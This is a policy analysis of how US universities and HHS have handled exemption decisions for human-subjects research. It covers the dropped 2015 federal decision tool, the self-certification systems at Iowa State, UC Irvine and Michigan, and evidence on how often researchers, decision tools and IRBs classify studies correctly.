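Using the tool would have been voluntary. Each institution would have decided whether to accept its results and who could operate it, so a university could have ignored it and kept having staff confirm exemptions. HHS also proposed to clarify that the Common Rule gives IRBs no authority to review, change or reject most exempt research. Presumably a university could still have required such a review under its own policies, but it could less easily have said that federal rules were the reason.

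Institutions would also have had to keep a record of each exemption, listing the study's name, the investigator's name and the exemption category. Saving the tool's output would have been enough. The 2015 proposal did not require audits. HHS acknowledged that this did not resolve an earlier concern, since a researcher with a conflict of interest would be supplying the tool's information. It asked whether to add an audit requirement, and noted that institutions could check exemptions afterwards even without one.

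This proposal was stricter than the existing rule for researchers whose universities let them decide alone whether their work was exempt. Those universities would have had to provide the tool or have someone else decide.

### The objections and the replies

According to the Federal Register, about 280 of the more than 2,100 comments on the whole package addressed the exemption proposal. About half supported it and half opposed it. It is hard to conclude much from this split, because a large majority said they could not respond adequately without seeing the tool. Many supporters also attached conditions, such as seeing the tool first.

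Hurley and Avrakotos likewise complained that it was impossible to evaluate whether an unseen tool would reduce work without weakening the protection of subjects. They also reported that some people in the field doubted anyone could build one, since nobody had succeeded in the decades since the first regulations. UC Irvine now runs a tool that handles some studies and refers the rest to staff, so building one is possible. We still don't know how accurate a federal version would have been.

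HHS had also not published its privacy standards, consent templates or revised list of procedures eligible for expedited review. One commenter argued that it would be unlawful to issue a final rule before the public had seen them. Some of the proposed exemptions depended on the privacy standards, so HHS could hardly have finished a tool that applied those exemptions. But it could have shown people a prototype that covered the exemptions already in force.

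Commenters who discussed the tool's merits disagreed about whether researchers could be trusted with it. Some thought researchers would have a conflict of interest in exempting their own studies, and some feared that they would enter misleading answers to "game the system". Others replied that this risk was remote, and that researchers could already mislead an IRB in their applications. They added that a good tool could check some of the answers, for example by comparing the funding source with the university's grant records or asking the researcher to upload her questionnaire.

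The comparison with IRB applications is fair for someone who sets out to lie. But a web tool also gives instant feedback, which makes it easy to give a false answer without having planned to. A researcher who says she will record names, and finds that this sends her to a reviewer, can change her answer in a few seconds. She might also change her study to match, which would be good, or she might not. The tool could log changed answers so that someone could check them later.

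A harder problem was that some exemption categories are too subtle for a simple form. Some commenters thought that even experienced IRB staff might struggle with the proposed categories, and that researchers would need a lot of guidance to enter accurate information. *Changes to Common Rule would change exemptions*, another trade article, quotes a skeptic named Stockdale on the phrase "commonly accepted educational settings". He says his office might count a library, depending on what happens there, though people tend to assume the phrase means schools.

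In Stockdale's example, the staff interpret the exemption more broadly than researchers do. A researcher who used the tool without help might therefore submit an exempt library study for review. The tool could refer every ambiguous setting to staff, but it would save little time if it referred too many studies. It would probably work best for anonymous surveys, where most of the questions are about facts.

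Hurley and Avrakotos also quote Celia Fisher, who directed Fordham University's Center for Ethics Education. She argued that institutions should have to provide more training in research ethics before the government relied on researchers' judgment, because subjects would otherwise suffer for the researchers' inexperience. Her argument is stronger against unaided self-certification than against the tool, which was supposed to leave less to the researcher's judgment. But researchers would still have to understand the tool's questions to answer them accurately.

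Commenters in the Federal Register doubted that the safe harbor would help much outside the federal government, because an agency's promise to accept the tool's results would probably not protect a university from a lawsuit by a third party. Some doubted that their institutions would let researchers use the tool at all, at least until it had been shown to work. Others thought an institution should not be held responsible for the outcome of a decision it took no part in. A few requests were easier to satisfy, such as adding a warning to the tool that state restrictions would still apply to exempt studies.

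Some institutions feared that researchers would stop talking to IRB staff. One large academic organization wrote that researchers were confused about the exempt categories and needed careful conversations to understand where their projects belonged. A large research university questioned the need for a tool, arguing that properly designed oversight of exempt research should take minimal time. Supporters of the tool reported long waits at their own institutions, so oversight there was evidently not always designed properly. Researchers could also still have asked IRB staff for help if the tool had been adopted. Stockdale predicted that some would, and that a small number would find a way to exempt research that did not qualify.

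One large academic center wanted an expert to check studies at institutions that care for vulnerable people. The tool could have included a question about who the subjects are, so that those studies went to a reviewer and everyone else could still use the tool.

### What HHS decided in 2017

In the final rule, HHS declined to adopt the proposal "at this time". It did not provide a tool or require institutions to document exemptions, and it let them keep choosing who decides whether research is exempt. HHS said people had found it difficult to comment in detail without a tool to evaluate. It did not endorse the objections about conflicts of interest or false answers. It still believed that a "well-designed, tested, and validated" tool could be useful, and promised to keep exploring one.

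HHS also dropped other unfinished parts of the package that relied on standards it had not yet put forward, or rewrote them so that they no longer relied on those standards. If it did develop an exemption tool, it would publish a separate notice so that the public could comment on the tool and on whether to use it for exemption decisions under the new rule.

| | 2011 notice | 2015 proposal | 2017 rule |
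|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the study | The researcher, on a short form | The federal tool or a knowledgeable person | Whoever the institution chooses |
| When work can begin | On filing, unless the institution intervenes | After a ruling of exempt | When the institution's policy allows |
| General duty to keep records | The registration form | Study, investigator and category | None |
| Required audits | A random sample | None | None |
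| Federal safe harbor | None proposed | Yes, if the answers are accurate | None |

HHS gave no separate reason for dropping the duty to keep records, which did not depend on the tool. A university can list each study's name, investigator and exemption category in a spreadsheet. With such records, each institution could later have checked a sample of its exemptions. The final rule still let universities allow researchers to certify their own exemptions without a tool.

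### What has happened since

HHS set no deadline for its work on the tool. The menu on OHRP's website lists decision charts for the revised rule but no exemption decision tool. This is weak evidence that OHRP never issued one, since a menu may leave things out. The charts are a poor substitute for what HHS proposed, because they lack the safe harbor that was supposed to change universities' behavior.

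The idea of matching review to risk is still popular. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) gives policymakers 53 unranked options for reducing researchers' administrative work. It suggests that agencies could exempt from oversight the research activities that have lower safety, security or ethical risks. It treats the existing levels of human subjects review as one possible model for other regulations.

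The committee also thinks that universities sometimes create unnecessary work by going beyond federal requirements, and that they could help by doing this less. Confirming every exemption is an obvious candidate for cutting. But this advice will not persuade a university that fears being cited for a violation, which is why HHS had offered the safe harbor.

The National Academies committee favors decision tools in general. It points to the scorecards and decision trees that financial firms use to sort risks, and it expects AI to automate some compliance work if agencies add safeguards. It adds that someone must keep checking whether new information changes an activity's risk. A form that a researcher completes once, before starting the work, cannot provide that ongoing check.

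It also suggests that agencies test new tools before launching them, through the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of federal agencies and research institutions that has piloted an exemption tool. The committee warns that smaller institutions may lack the resources to take part in such trials, which would skew the results toward wealthy universities, and that agencies may reject whatever the trials produce.

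Even if agencies like the idea, they may not have the staff to carry it out. The committee notes that the federal workforce is shrinking and that many of its options take time and money at the start. It also notes that the White House budget office never created a Research Policy Board, though a 2016 law required it to do so within a year. The office's authority to create the board expired in 2021. HHS had only promised to explore a tool, which was a much weaker commitment than that legal duty.

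HHS is considering widening the exemptions. If it does so without changing who decides whether a study qualifies, universities that confirm every exemption will have more to confirm. Researchers should still benefit, because confirmation should be quicker than IRB review. A new rulemaking would also be a good time to publish a decision tool, with questions written for the new categories.

### Why HHS should have tested it first

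HHS could have tested a rough prototype by asking researchers to answer the tool's questions about, for example, 500 old applications and comparing the results with the IRB staff's earlier rulings. Many commenters in the Federal Register wanted something similar, with institutions and researchers testing the tool before anyone relied on it. A trial would have shown whether researchers understood the questions and how many studies the tool referred to staff, and it would have given both sides something specific to debate.

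It is unclear whether a successful trial would have saved the proposal. People who object in principle to researchers exempting their own work would still have objected, and no trial could show how courts would treat a university that relied on the tool. But most commenters said they could not judge the idea, and a trial might have led many of them to come down for or against it. HHS had also received a warning in 2011, when commenters asked for more details about registration, but four years later it requested comments on something even less finished.

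The safe harbor was a further reason to test the tool, because agencies would presume that its answers were right. A badly worded question in a federal tool would produce the same mistake everywhere, while a staff member's misunderstanding of an exemption affects only one university. Without required audits, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for years. An AI developer or funder that gave researchers a similar form could also repeat a mistake across many experiments.

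## How do universities that let researchers certify their own exemptions run the process?

In 2017 HHS dropped its plan for a federal tool, but Iowa State University, UC Irvine and the University of Michigan have each built their own. All three exclude projects they consider unsuitable for a form, ask researchers mostly factual questions about the rest, keep the answers, and check some of the studies later. They differ in how much they exclude and in what researchers must do before starting.

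### Iowa State's wizard

Iowa State's online form can certify simple studies as exempt, such as anonymous surveys, interviews on topics that aren't sensitive, and taste tests of ordinary food. According to the university's guide, *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024), the whole project must fit the exemption categories the form handles and pose little or no risk. It can't involve children, prisoners, undocumented immigrants, the researcher's subordinates or other vulnerable groups. Everyone who obtains consent, collects data or sees identifiable records must work or study at Iowa State, and nobody on the team may have a conflict of interest related to the research. The university must trust the lead researcher to run a study without a supervisor, which presumably rules out most students.

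Outside funding, whether government or private, also disqualifies a project from self-certification. If a foundation gave the sociologist $2,000 for her anonymous survey of nurses, she would have to send a regular application to IRB staff, even though the survey would still be exempt. Iowa State doesn't explain this rule, but it may want to avoid mistakes in research for which a sponsor could hold it responsible.

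An eligible researcher goes through these steps:

1. She answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and lists the study's personnel in a table. She doesn't have to write anything in her own words.
2. The software works out from her answers whether it can certify the study. If it can't, a notice appears in the form, and she has to file a regular application and wait for staff to review it.
3. She and her department chair sign the form, and she submits it.
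4. Within 30 days, she describes the study in writing on a separate verification form. If she misses the deadline, the university withdraws the first form and she has to start again.
5. The university releases the certificate as soon as she submits the description, and she can begin once she receives it.
6. Staff compare the description with her answers. They revoke the certificate if the two contradict each other, or if the description shows that the project was not eligible for the wizard. If they have questions, she has 15 days to reply.

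The chair has to sign before the researcher starts, so technically one other person must agree. Iowa State's guide doesn't describe what the chair should check, and nobody in the IRB office needs to read the study first.

The written description is probably the best idea in the system, because it can expose honest mistakes that a yes-or-no question can't. Suppose the sociologist answers that her survey is anonymous, but then writes that she will email each nurse a personal link and send reminders to those who haven't replied. Her software must be tracking who has replied, so staff will want to know whether it also links people to their answers. Without the description, her answer would look the same as a correct one. The description won't help, though, if she forgets to mention the reminders.

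The researcher receives the certificate before staff make the comparison, so she might have surveyed half the nurses by the time they revoke it. This is probably tolerable for questions about sleep. The guide sets no deadline for the comparison and has no instructions for data she has already collected.

Iowa State says it will reduce or drop verification once it has confirmed that the form works. It tested the wizard extensively with users but still expects some of them to misread questions. Checking every study at first makes sense because a small sample could easily miss rare mistakes. Dropping the check would be riskier than reducing it, because new researchers keep arriving and the university may reword its questions. Comparing descriptions for a small random share of studies would take little work.

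### UC Irvine's register

UC Irvine lets researchers start sooner. According to its *Do You Need IRB Review?* (2026), a researcher opens an application in the university's online system, attaches a written account of the study, ticks a box to attest that her answers qualify it for self-determination, and completes a few related questions. She can then begin the study, but she must not submit the application. Its status stays at "Pre-Submission", which presumably doesn't distinguish a finished determination from an abandoned draft, and she never receives a confirmation. But the university has a record that staff can check later, much as in OHRP's file-and-begin example, and the researcher can send a sponsor a PDF of the application as proof.

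UC Irvine's *Exempt Self Determination Process and Updated Exempt Protocol Narrative* (2018) told researchers to keep a copy of the completed tool with their research records, and offered to have staff confirm the result if the researcher preferred this or the sponsor required it. Now, if a researcher submits a study that qualifies for self-determination, the IRB sends it back for the researcher to decide, according to UC Irvine's *The Exempt Self-Determination Process at UCI* (2025). The same letter assures sponsors that a completed self-determination counts as official IRB confirmation. Iowa State, in contrast, forbids researchers to use a wizard certificate as evidence of IRB review for a grant or contract.

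Self-determination can save researchers at UC Irvine a lot of time. The university's 2026 guide lists a review time of four to six weeks for exempt and expedited applications, which is longer than the typical wait at Ohio State.

The tool covers only some of the research in each of categories 1 to 4. UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP*, a web page for researchers, excludes any study that needs limited IRB review. It also restricts category 4 to information or samples that are publicly available and come from outside the university. The university's 2022 policy had allowed self-determination for the whole category. A researcher who wants to copy figures from private records without recording names therefore now needs the IRB's confirmation, even though federal law exempts the work.

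UC Irvine makes a vague federal condition for category 3 easier to apply. The Common Rule requires a benign intervention to be "brief in duration", which UC Irvine's web page specifies as minutes to hours in a single day. An experiment in which adults solve puzzles with a chatbot for an hour would meet this limit, but adding a second session the next morning would exceed it.

Besides the health records, foreign research and financial interests covered earlier, the same page excludes work that the Department of Justice or the Department of Energy supports, observations of clinical care, and many uses of the university's own student and employment records. Researchers also can't use the tool if they specifically recruit American Indian or Alaska Native tribes, undocumented people, or adults who may not be able to give consent. Several exclusions of this kind apply only to targeted recruitment,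 so a researcher can answer from her plan without predicting who will turn up.

The sociologist could therefore use the tool even with a foundation grant. She could not use it if the nurses worked in Canada, and probably could not if she took their addresses from the university's employment files.

UC Irvine's *The Exempt Self Determination Process at UCI* (2024) includes the assurance a researcher gives when she uses the process. She confirms that her information is accurate to the best of her knowledge, that she has discussed the study with her department chair, and that the team has completed its ethics training. She also agrees to keep the study's records for ten years after it ends and to accept routine monitoring. Undergraduates in the campus research program can use the process too, with a faculty sponsor who shares the responsibility.

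At least one other University of California campus has a similar arrangement. UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) describes a tool that lets researchers decide for themselves whether a project fits categories 1 to 4, with some exceptions.

### Michigan's decision tree

At the University of Michigan, a researcher doesn't need to know in advance whether her study is exempt. *Changes to the eResearch Application for Interaction/Intervention Exemptions* (2018) describes how the university merged its application forms that June. Everyone whose research involves contact with people now starts the same form. If an answer disqualifies her study from exemption, the researcher continues with the full IRB application; otherwise, she may be able to generate an exemption letter herself at the end. Michigan used to call this self-determination and now calls it a system-generated determination.

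The University of Michigan's *Exempt Human Subjects Research Decision Trees* (2024) sets out the questions for exemption categories 1 to 4. The first question in the category 2 tree is whether the study consists of surveys, interviews, tests or observation. If not, the study goes to comprehensive IRB review, Michigan's term for expedited or full board review. The next question is whether children take part. If they do, the study also goes to comprehensive review unless it involves only educational tests, or observation of public behavior without interaction.

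The researcher then states whether her data will be identifiable and, if so, whether they are sensitive. Identifiable, sensitive data require limited IRB review. For other studies, she also states whether she will use protected health information or data about the participants from other sources. If she will use neither, she can generate the letter; otherwise, the IRB must decide whether the study is exempt.

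Small changes to the nurse survey are enough to reach each of the four outcomes.

| Version of the study | What settles it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey about sleep | No health records or outside data | System-generated letter |
| The same survey with names | Identifiable, but probably not sensitive | System-generated letter |
| Named nurses, asked about drug errors | Identifiable and sensitive | Limited IRB review |
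| Named survey about sleep, matched to the hospital's shift records | Participant data from another source | IRB decides |
| Survey of 15-year-old hospital volunteers | Survey of children | Comprehensive IRB review |

This otherwise careful decision tree appears to send educational tests of children to limited review if the scores are identifiable and sensitive, though the federal rule doesn't allow that form of the exemption for children, as the University of Michigan's *Exempt Human Subjects Research* (2025) notes. An IRB member handles every limited review and would probably notice the mistake. But if a similar mistake led to a system-generated letter, nobody would see it unless the university audited the study.

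Michigan is stricter than UC Irvine about reusing data. No path in its category 4 decision tree ends in a system-generated letter, so the IRB has to decide even when the information is public. The IRB also has to decide on category 3 studies in which the intervention happens more than once or the researcher will deceive people who have agreed to be misled.

The University of Michigan's *Joint Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs)* (2025) also bars researchers from generating an exemption letter if they use data covered by federal health privacy or student records law, work in a comprehensively embargoed country, or disclose a financial conflict of interest. The health privacy rule makes the option uncommon at the medical school. Outside funding does not disqualify a study. Key members of the team must have completed the university's training, and students need a faculty advisor on the study.

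The University of Michigan's *IRB Health Sciences and Behavioral Sciences Standard Operating Procedures* (2020) bars researchers from deciding on an exemption without the form "because of their inherent conflict of interest with their own research". The form works like OHRP's checklist in this respect, but some answers depend on judgment, so a researcher in a hurry can still decide that her data aren't sensitive.

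If a researcher qualifies for a system-generated letter but isn't sure that her study is exempt, the University of Michigan advises her to submit it to the IRB instead. This seems better than UC Irvine's practice of sending such studies back, because a researcher who has noticed a problem is the one staff most need to talk to. Michigan can probably do this more easily. It estimates that exempt review takes less than a week outside the medical school, so asking delays a researcher by only a few days. UC Irvine's staff would presumably get many more requests than they could handle quickly if they confirmed every study that an unsure researcher sent them.

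### What the exclusions do

| | Iowa State | UC Irvine | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Researchers allowed to lead a study without a supervisor | Faculty, staff and students | Lead researchers; students need a faculty advisor |
| Main exclusions | Any outside funding, outside team members, vulnerable groups, conflicts of interest | Health records, targeted recruitment of children, foreign research, financial interests, two federal funders | Health and student records, sensitive identifiable data, outside data about participants, financial conflicts |
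| When work can start | After two signatures and a written description | After the researcher completes the form and attests to it | After the researcher generates the letter |
| Later checks | Staff compare the description with the answers, and monitor some studies | Staff routinely review the accuracy of self-determinations | The IRB may audit the result |
| After an error | Staff revoke the certificate | No specific procedure in the guide | The IRB requires an amendment |

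Many of these exclusions, such as those for outside funding and foreign research, have nothing to do with whether a study is exempt. The universities may exclude these projects because other rules apply to them or because a mistake would cause more trouble. This sensibly limits the damage from a wrong answer, but staff still have to confirm many exempt studies. Iowa State's funding rule alone probably excludes a large share of faculty research.

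The conflict of interest exclusions apply to a researcher who owns shares in a company that makes sleeping pills, for example, but not to one who just wants to start work quickly. That wish is the more common reason to doubt a researcher's judgment of her own study.

The yes-or-no questions on the forms also call for judgment. Iowa State requires that a project pose little or no risk, and Michigan's policy limits exemption to research with no more than minimal risk. Both requirements add a judgment about risk that the federal categories leave out. All three universities also collect a written account of the research, which an auditor can compare with the answers. UC Irvine's researchers attach theirs to the application, and Michigan's form has asked for a description or an uploaded protocol since 2018. Only Iowa State says that staff compare the account with the answers for every study.

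Oregon's staff still verify every self-assessment before work begins, so a wrong answer does little harm. This lets the university's tool accept projects that Iowa State's wizard would reject. According to the University of Oregon's *Exempt Self Assessment Tool Instructions*, the tool also helps researchers find out which documents they need to submit. It saves them little time, though, because they must then wait for staff to verify their answers.

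### When a study changes

An accurate answer can become wrong if the researcher changes her plans. Iowa State has the strictest rules for this. A researcher there must redo the wizard before making certain changes, and if the revised study no longer qualifies, the form directs her to regular review. Every change of personnel needs prior approval, and a team that adds someone from another institution must file a regular application. She must also redo the wizard every three years for as long as the study runs.

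UC Irvine and Michigan leave more decisions about later changes to the researcher. UC Irvine's 2024 assurance lets researchers add or remove student researchers without telling anyone, but requires a new self-determination or IRB approval for major changes that raise the risk or substantially revise the research. Its 2026 guide is looser and calls for modifying the application only if the study no longer qualifies for self-determination. Michigan likewise requires an amendment only if a change would affect the exemption.

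Michigan's medical school gives examples of changes that don't need an amendment, including new team members, reformatted surveys, and a switch between online survey platforms. But a new platform might store email addresses that the old one didn't, so a survey of drug errors could stop being anonymous without any change to its questions. The researcher would have to report this if she noticed it, but she has no reason to check if she thinks switching platforms never matters.

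The best compromise may be for researchers to answer again only the few questions whose answers could have changed. A researcher who switches platforms would have to confirm whether the records identify anyone, but one who hires a student assistant would not have to do anything. Iowa State's personnel rule helps it enforce the ban on outside collaborators, but prior approval for every new assistant is a lot to require for an anonymous survey.

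### What the checks have found

Iowa State University's *PI Self-Assessment* (2019), a checklist for researchers whose exempt studies the university monitors, offers some evidence that studies depart from their original plans. It lists common findings from monitoring visits. Researchers had added vulnerable groups such as children or prisoners, changed the topics of their questions, collected identifiers they had said they would not collect, or let untrained people see the records. The list predates the wizard by five years, so staff had presumably already confirmed these studies as exempt, but that evidently didn't prevent later changes. However, the checklist gives no counts, and visits that compare a study with its original plan will naturally find changes more than other mistakes.

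The universities' guides and procedures don't include audit results for self-certified studies or specify how many studies the auditors check. Michigan's 2020 procedures state in one place that the IRB audits system-generated determinations and in another that they are "subject to audit". Its 2025 procedures include only the second statement. Neither document specifies a percentage, a selection method, or any special treatment for federally funded studies. UC Irvine describes its accuracy reviews as routine but doesn't give a rate.

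Michigan's remedy, an amendment, works better for some errors than others. A researcher who chose the wrong exemption category can correct the form and continue. If the study needed IRB review all along, an amendment can send it to a reviewer, but it can't undo what has already happened to the subjects. The procedures don't distinguish between these cases, though a published error rate would need to.

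Iowa State is in the best position to measure how often researchers make errors, because its staff compare every study that goes through its wizard with a written description. It could publish how many certificates it has issued, how many it has revoked, and which question the researcher misread in each revoked case. The count would probably be too low, since a researcher who misunderstands her own study may describe it wrongly in both the wizard and the written description. Other universities could still use the data to see which questions to rewrite before they build their own tools.

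## How often do researchers and decision tools get the classification wrong?

The best evidence comes from a trial at ten US universities between 2014 and 2017. Researchers put their studies through an automated form, and an IRB judged each study independently. When the form produced a decision, it matched the IRB's 81% of the time. The other 19% may include IRB errors as well as the form's, because IRBs disagree with one another about identical studies. The published summary doesn't separate wrong exemptions from needless reviews.

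### The wizard pilot

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, which then had 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions as members, tested whether researchers could use a form to decide exemptions accurately. It built the form, which it called a wizard, from OHRP's decision charts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. Ten universities volunteered for the trial, which covered 542 studies. Researchers took less than 15 minutes on average to answer the questions and get a decision.

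An IRB office takes much longer to confirm an exemption. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the medical campus finished 75% of its exempt reviews within 17 days, compared with 11 days for expedited reviews. Most of the 17 days is presumably waiting rather than work, but a researcher who could start based on the wizard's result would avoid the wait.

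The wizard didn't rule on every study, because its designers had built in checks that referred some of them to a person.

| What happened to the study | Number | Share of the 542 |
|---|---|---|
| The wizard processed it fully | 264 | 49% |
| The wizard flagged vulnerable subjects, a conflicting relationship or a similar concern | About 160 | About 30% |
| The wizard flagged answers that suggested confusion over definitions | 120 | 22% |

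An instructor who wants to study her own students has a conflicting relationship, as does a therapist who wants to study her clients. The wizard was supposed to refer studies like these, so the 30% is not a failure. But the summary doesn't include how many of these studies the IRBs found exempt, so we don't know how many referrals were unnecessary.

The 120 confused cases are more worrying because these researchers had trouble with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects", which come before any of the exemption categories. A researcher might, for example, say that she will interview people and also that her project has no human subjects. A form can catch answers that contradict each other, but not a misunderstanding that a researcher applies consistently. The wizard's developers later added a list of activities that don't count as research and explanations of the terms, such as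 the difference between observing people and interacting with them.

### How 81% became 94%

The wizard and the IRBs disagreed on about 50 of the 264 studies. A case-by-case review found possible explanations for up to 33 of these. In at least 10 cases the university had applied stricter criteria than the federal rules require, and in up to 23 the researcher had misunderstood the exempt categories. Counting all 33 as agreements leaves 17 disagreements and raises the agreement rate to 94%, the highest plausible figure according to the Association for Psychological Science.

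| What counts as agreement | Studies out of 264 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The wizard and the IRB gave the same ruling | About 214 | 81% |
| The same, plus 10 cases of stricter local rules | About 224 | 85% |
| The same, plus 23 cases of misunderstanding | About 247 | 94% |

Setting aside the stricter local rules is reasonable because the wizard applied the federal rule, and a university that wants to review more can add its own questions to the form.

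Excluding the researchers' misunderstandings is much harder to justify. It would make sense in a test of the wizard's logic, meaning whether the form gives the right ruling when the answers are right. But under self-certification, nobody corrects the answers before the study starts. If the sociologist mistakes coded records for anonymous ones, the wizard may exempt a study that needed review. According to Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024), the university's form can determine exempt status correctly only if every answer is accurate. Misunderstandings are therefore one of the main risks of letting researchers decide, and a test of self-certification has to count them.

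The better figure for a researcher working alone with the pilot wizard is therefore about 85%. With only 264 studies, chance could move this by about four percentage points either way. All the reported adjustments also raise the rate. Some of the 214 agreements may have been luck, because a researcher can misread a question and still reach the right ruling, or the wizard and the IRB can make the same mistake.

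The people who wrote the summary also revised the wizard, so they had some interest in its success. To their credit, they reported the lower figure first and described its faults.

### Wrong exemptions or needless reviews?

The summary combines all disagreements between the wizard and an IRB into one total. It doesn't show how often the wizard exempted a study that the IRB thought needed review, which would be dangerous, or how often the wizard didn't exempt a study that the IRB did, which would be merely cautious.

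Suppose the IRBs judged 214 of the 264 studies exempt and 50 in need of review. A form that classified every study as exempt would agree with the IRBs 81% of the time but miss all 50 that needed review. A form that caught all 50 but also sent 50 exempt studies to review would have the same agreement rate. Only the second form would be useful, because every study that needed review would get it and researchers would still avoid review for 164 studies.

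The real wizard was presumably somewhere in between, but it seems to have often been more lenient than the IRBs. In the 10 cases of stricter local rules, the IRB must have asked for more review than the wizard indicated. The developers' most important finding was that the wizard didn't screen adequately for sensitive information, such as reports of crimes or substance abuse, when researchers collected identifiable data. This gap would tend to produce wrong exemptions.

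The developers responded by adding questions about drug and alcohol use, explicit sexual behavior, mental illness, criminal behavior, immigration status and personal finances. The revised wizard refers a study to the IRB if the researcher will collect identifiers along with information on any of these topics. It might still miss the survey that asks named nurses about drug errors, which aren't drug use and usually aren't crimes. The developers could close this gap by also asking, as the Common Rule does, whether the answers could harm subjects if they leaked, but then the researcher would have to judge the risk herself.

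They also limited the wizard to surveys, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of existing data, and moved the disqualifying questions to the start. In a live demonstration, a researcher learned in less than four minutes that her project was ineligible. These changes probably make the wizard's rulings more accurate, partly because people now decide more of the difficult studies. A tool can reach almost any level of agreement if it refers enough studies to people, so an agreement rate means little without the share of studies that the tool decided.

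A second trial compared the new version with the judgment of an IRB staff member. Temple University took part, and its instructions for researchers, *IRB Wizard*, list Harvard, the University of Michigan and New York University among the other participants. Each researcher completed the wizard, received an unofficial determination, and pasted a response code into their ordinary IRB application. The partnership planned to let universities run the wizard on their own systems if the trial succeeded. The summary of the pilot describes this trial as still in progress and gives no results.

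Neither trial could show whether researchers would slant their answers to avoid review, because every study was going to an IRB anyway and researchers gained nothing by getting an exempt result from the wizard. Opponents of the tool that HHS proposed in 2015 had worried that researchers would do this, but the worry applies only when a tool's ruling is enough to let the researcher start.

### How often unaided researchers get it wrong

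The closest thing to an error rate for researchers without a decision tool is one administrator's estimate. DeLussey, the IRB operations supervisor in Philadelphia, told Young that about 10% of studies submitted as exempt don't qualify. Most of these are chart reviews, in which researchers reuse patients' medical records.

This may not be typical. A children's hospital has more studies that can't be exempt than most universities do, and its researchers know someone will check their claims, so they may not read the rule very carefully. The 10% also doesn't show how many of the studies that needed review were submitted as exempt, which is the figure that matters most for the subjects.

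DeLussey attributes the mistaken claims to researchers who want the lowest level of oversight. Erica Heath, a consultant and retired IRB director whom Young also interviewed, thinks most mistakes happen because the definitions are hard to understand. The pilot supports Heath to some extent, because 120 sets of answers looked confused, and a researcher trying to trick the form would probably have kept her answers consistent.

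Institutional staff also misclassify studies. *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* describes a screening process that handled 377 research proposals between 2013 and 2015, before they went to the military's IRB. The screeners waived IRB review for 35 proposals and stopped 13 that had serious flaws. The IRB then found that 8 of the remaining 329 also qualified for waivers. The screeners therefore missed 8 of the 43 qualifying proposals, or about 19%, and sent them to the IRB needlessly. The IRB doesn't seem to have looked at the 35 waived proposals, so any wrong exemptions among them would not appear in the figures.

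### Whether the IRBs were right

Using an agreement rate to measure accuracy assumes that the IRB's ruling is correct. But if IRBs often disagree about the same study, no tool can match all their rulings.

*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one study through 14 hospitals. Nurses in the study recorded operational failures on pocket cards during their shifts and then completed a survey. One hospital accepted the coordinating university's approval. Of the 13 IRBs that reviewed the study themselves, 11 used expedited review and 2 sent it to the full board. Two of these 13 picked at random would have chosen the same level of review about 72% of the time.

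That is lower than the wizard's 81%, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. The lower figure concerns a single study, and the IRBs differed over whether it needed full-board review, while the pilot was about exemption. The coordinators also gave every hospital the same protocol and a ready-made application that another IRB had already approved, which probably made the IRBs agree more than if each had received a differently worded application.

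All 13 IRBs may also have been too strict. Patel and colleagues say that the nurses reported failures anonymously, and anonymous surveys of adults are normally exempt. Some other detail of the study may have ruled out an exemption, and the coordinators had applied for expedited review. But if the study qualified, a tool that correctly exempted it would have disagreed with all 13 IRBs.

Other studies have found similar variation. *Applying the institutional review board data repository approach to manage ethical considerations* describes two, from 2007 and 2013, in which researchers sent identical medical education research proposals to IRBs across the country. The IRBs differed significantly in the type of review they required, the changes they asked for and the time they took.

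IRBs may be too strict about exempt research more often than they are too lenient. In *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research*, Loe, Winkelman and Robertson (2016) examined the policies of 50 leading research institutions and found "over-compliance", in which exempt studies often go through the same process as non-exempt ones. The study covered policies rather than individual rulings, so it doesn't prove that the pilot's IRBs misclassified anything. But staff who are used to reviewing everything may be reluctant to call a study exempt, and when they wrongly call one non-exempt, a tool that classified it correctly appears to have made a mistake.

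IRBs also mistakenly exempt research that needs full review. Patel and colleagues describe how the Johns Hopkins IRB exempted a large project to reduce bloodstream infections in Michigan hospitals. After the researchers published their results, OHRP said that Hopkins and the hospitals should have obtained full IRB approval and patients' consent. If a wizard had also exempted the project, a trial like the pilot would have recorded that the wizard and the IRB agreed.

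When the pilot ended, there was little evidence on how reliable its answer key was. Tsan, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated how well IRBs follow the Common Rule's criteria for levels of review. They set out to do so by comparing IRBs' choices of review level with those determined from OHRP's material, which is a better standard than another IRB's opinion.

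A tool can make rulings more consistent without making them more accurate. The VA Office of Research and Development created an Electronic Determination Aid to reduce variability in decisions about research at veterans' hospitals. As with the proposed federal tool, one badly worded question could lead every hospital to make the same mistake, although that mistake would be easier to find and fix than errors arising from many different local practices.

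### Wisconsin's tool for quality improvement

The University of Wisconsin–Madison has used self-certification to decide whether a project counts as research at all. Hospitals constantly run quality improvement projects, such as changing how nurses hand over patients between shifts. Like the ward manager's questionnaire, these projects often aren't research under the Common Rule. According to *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017), so many people asked the university's health sciences IRB to confirm that their projects weren't research that the requests took up a full-time reviewer.

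The IRB office turned its chart comparing research with quality improvement, and the questions staff asked by phone or in person, into a decision tree that project leaders could complete themselves. University lawyers reviewed the idea before the office piloted the tool in 2013. Formal submissions fell by 30% in the first year and another 30% in the second, which would leave them at about half their original level. Staff used the saved time for exemptions and expedited reviews.

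Gretchen Anding, the office's assistant director, said that project leaders had misread the questions a few times and certified research as quality improvement. Another office stopped these projects and sent them back to the IRB. Staff then worked out which question had caused the confusion and improved the tool.

This shows that a simple form can save an IRB a lot of work and that people will use it, but it is much weaker evidence of accuracy. Submissions fall whenever the tool clears a project, rightly or wrongly, so wrongly clearing research would have reduced them even more. The few known mistakes are the ones that happened to reach an office that noticed them. Anding doesn't mention an audit of the other certificates, and a small project that didn't need money or data from another office might never have been checked again.

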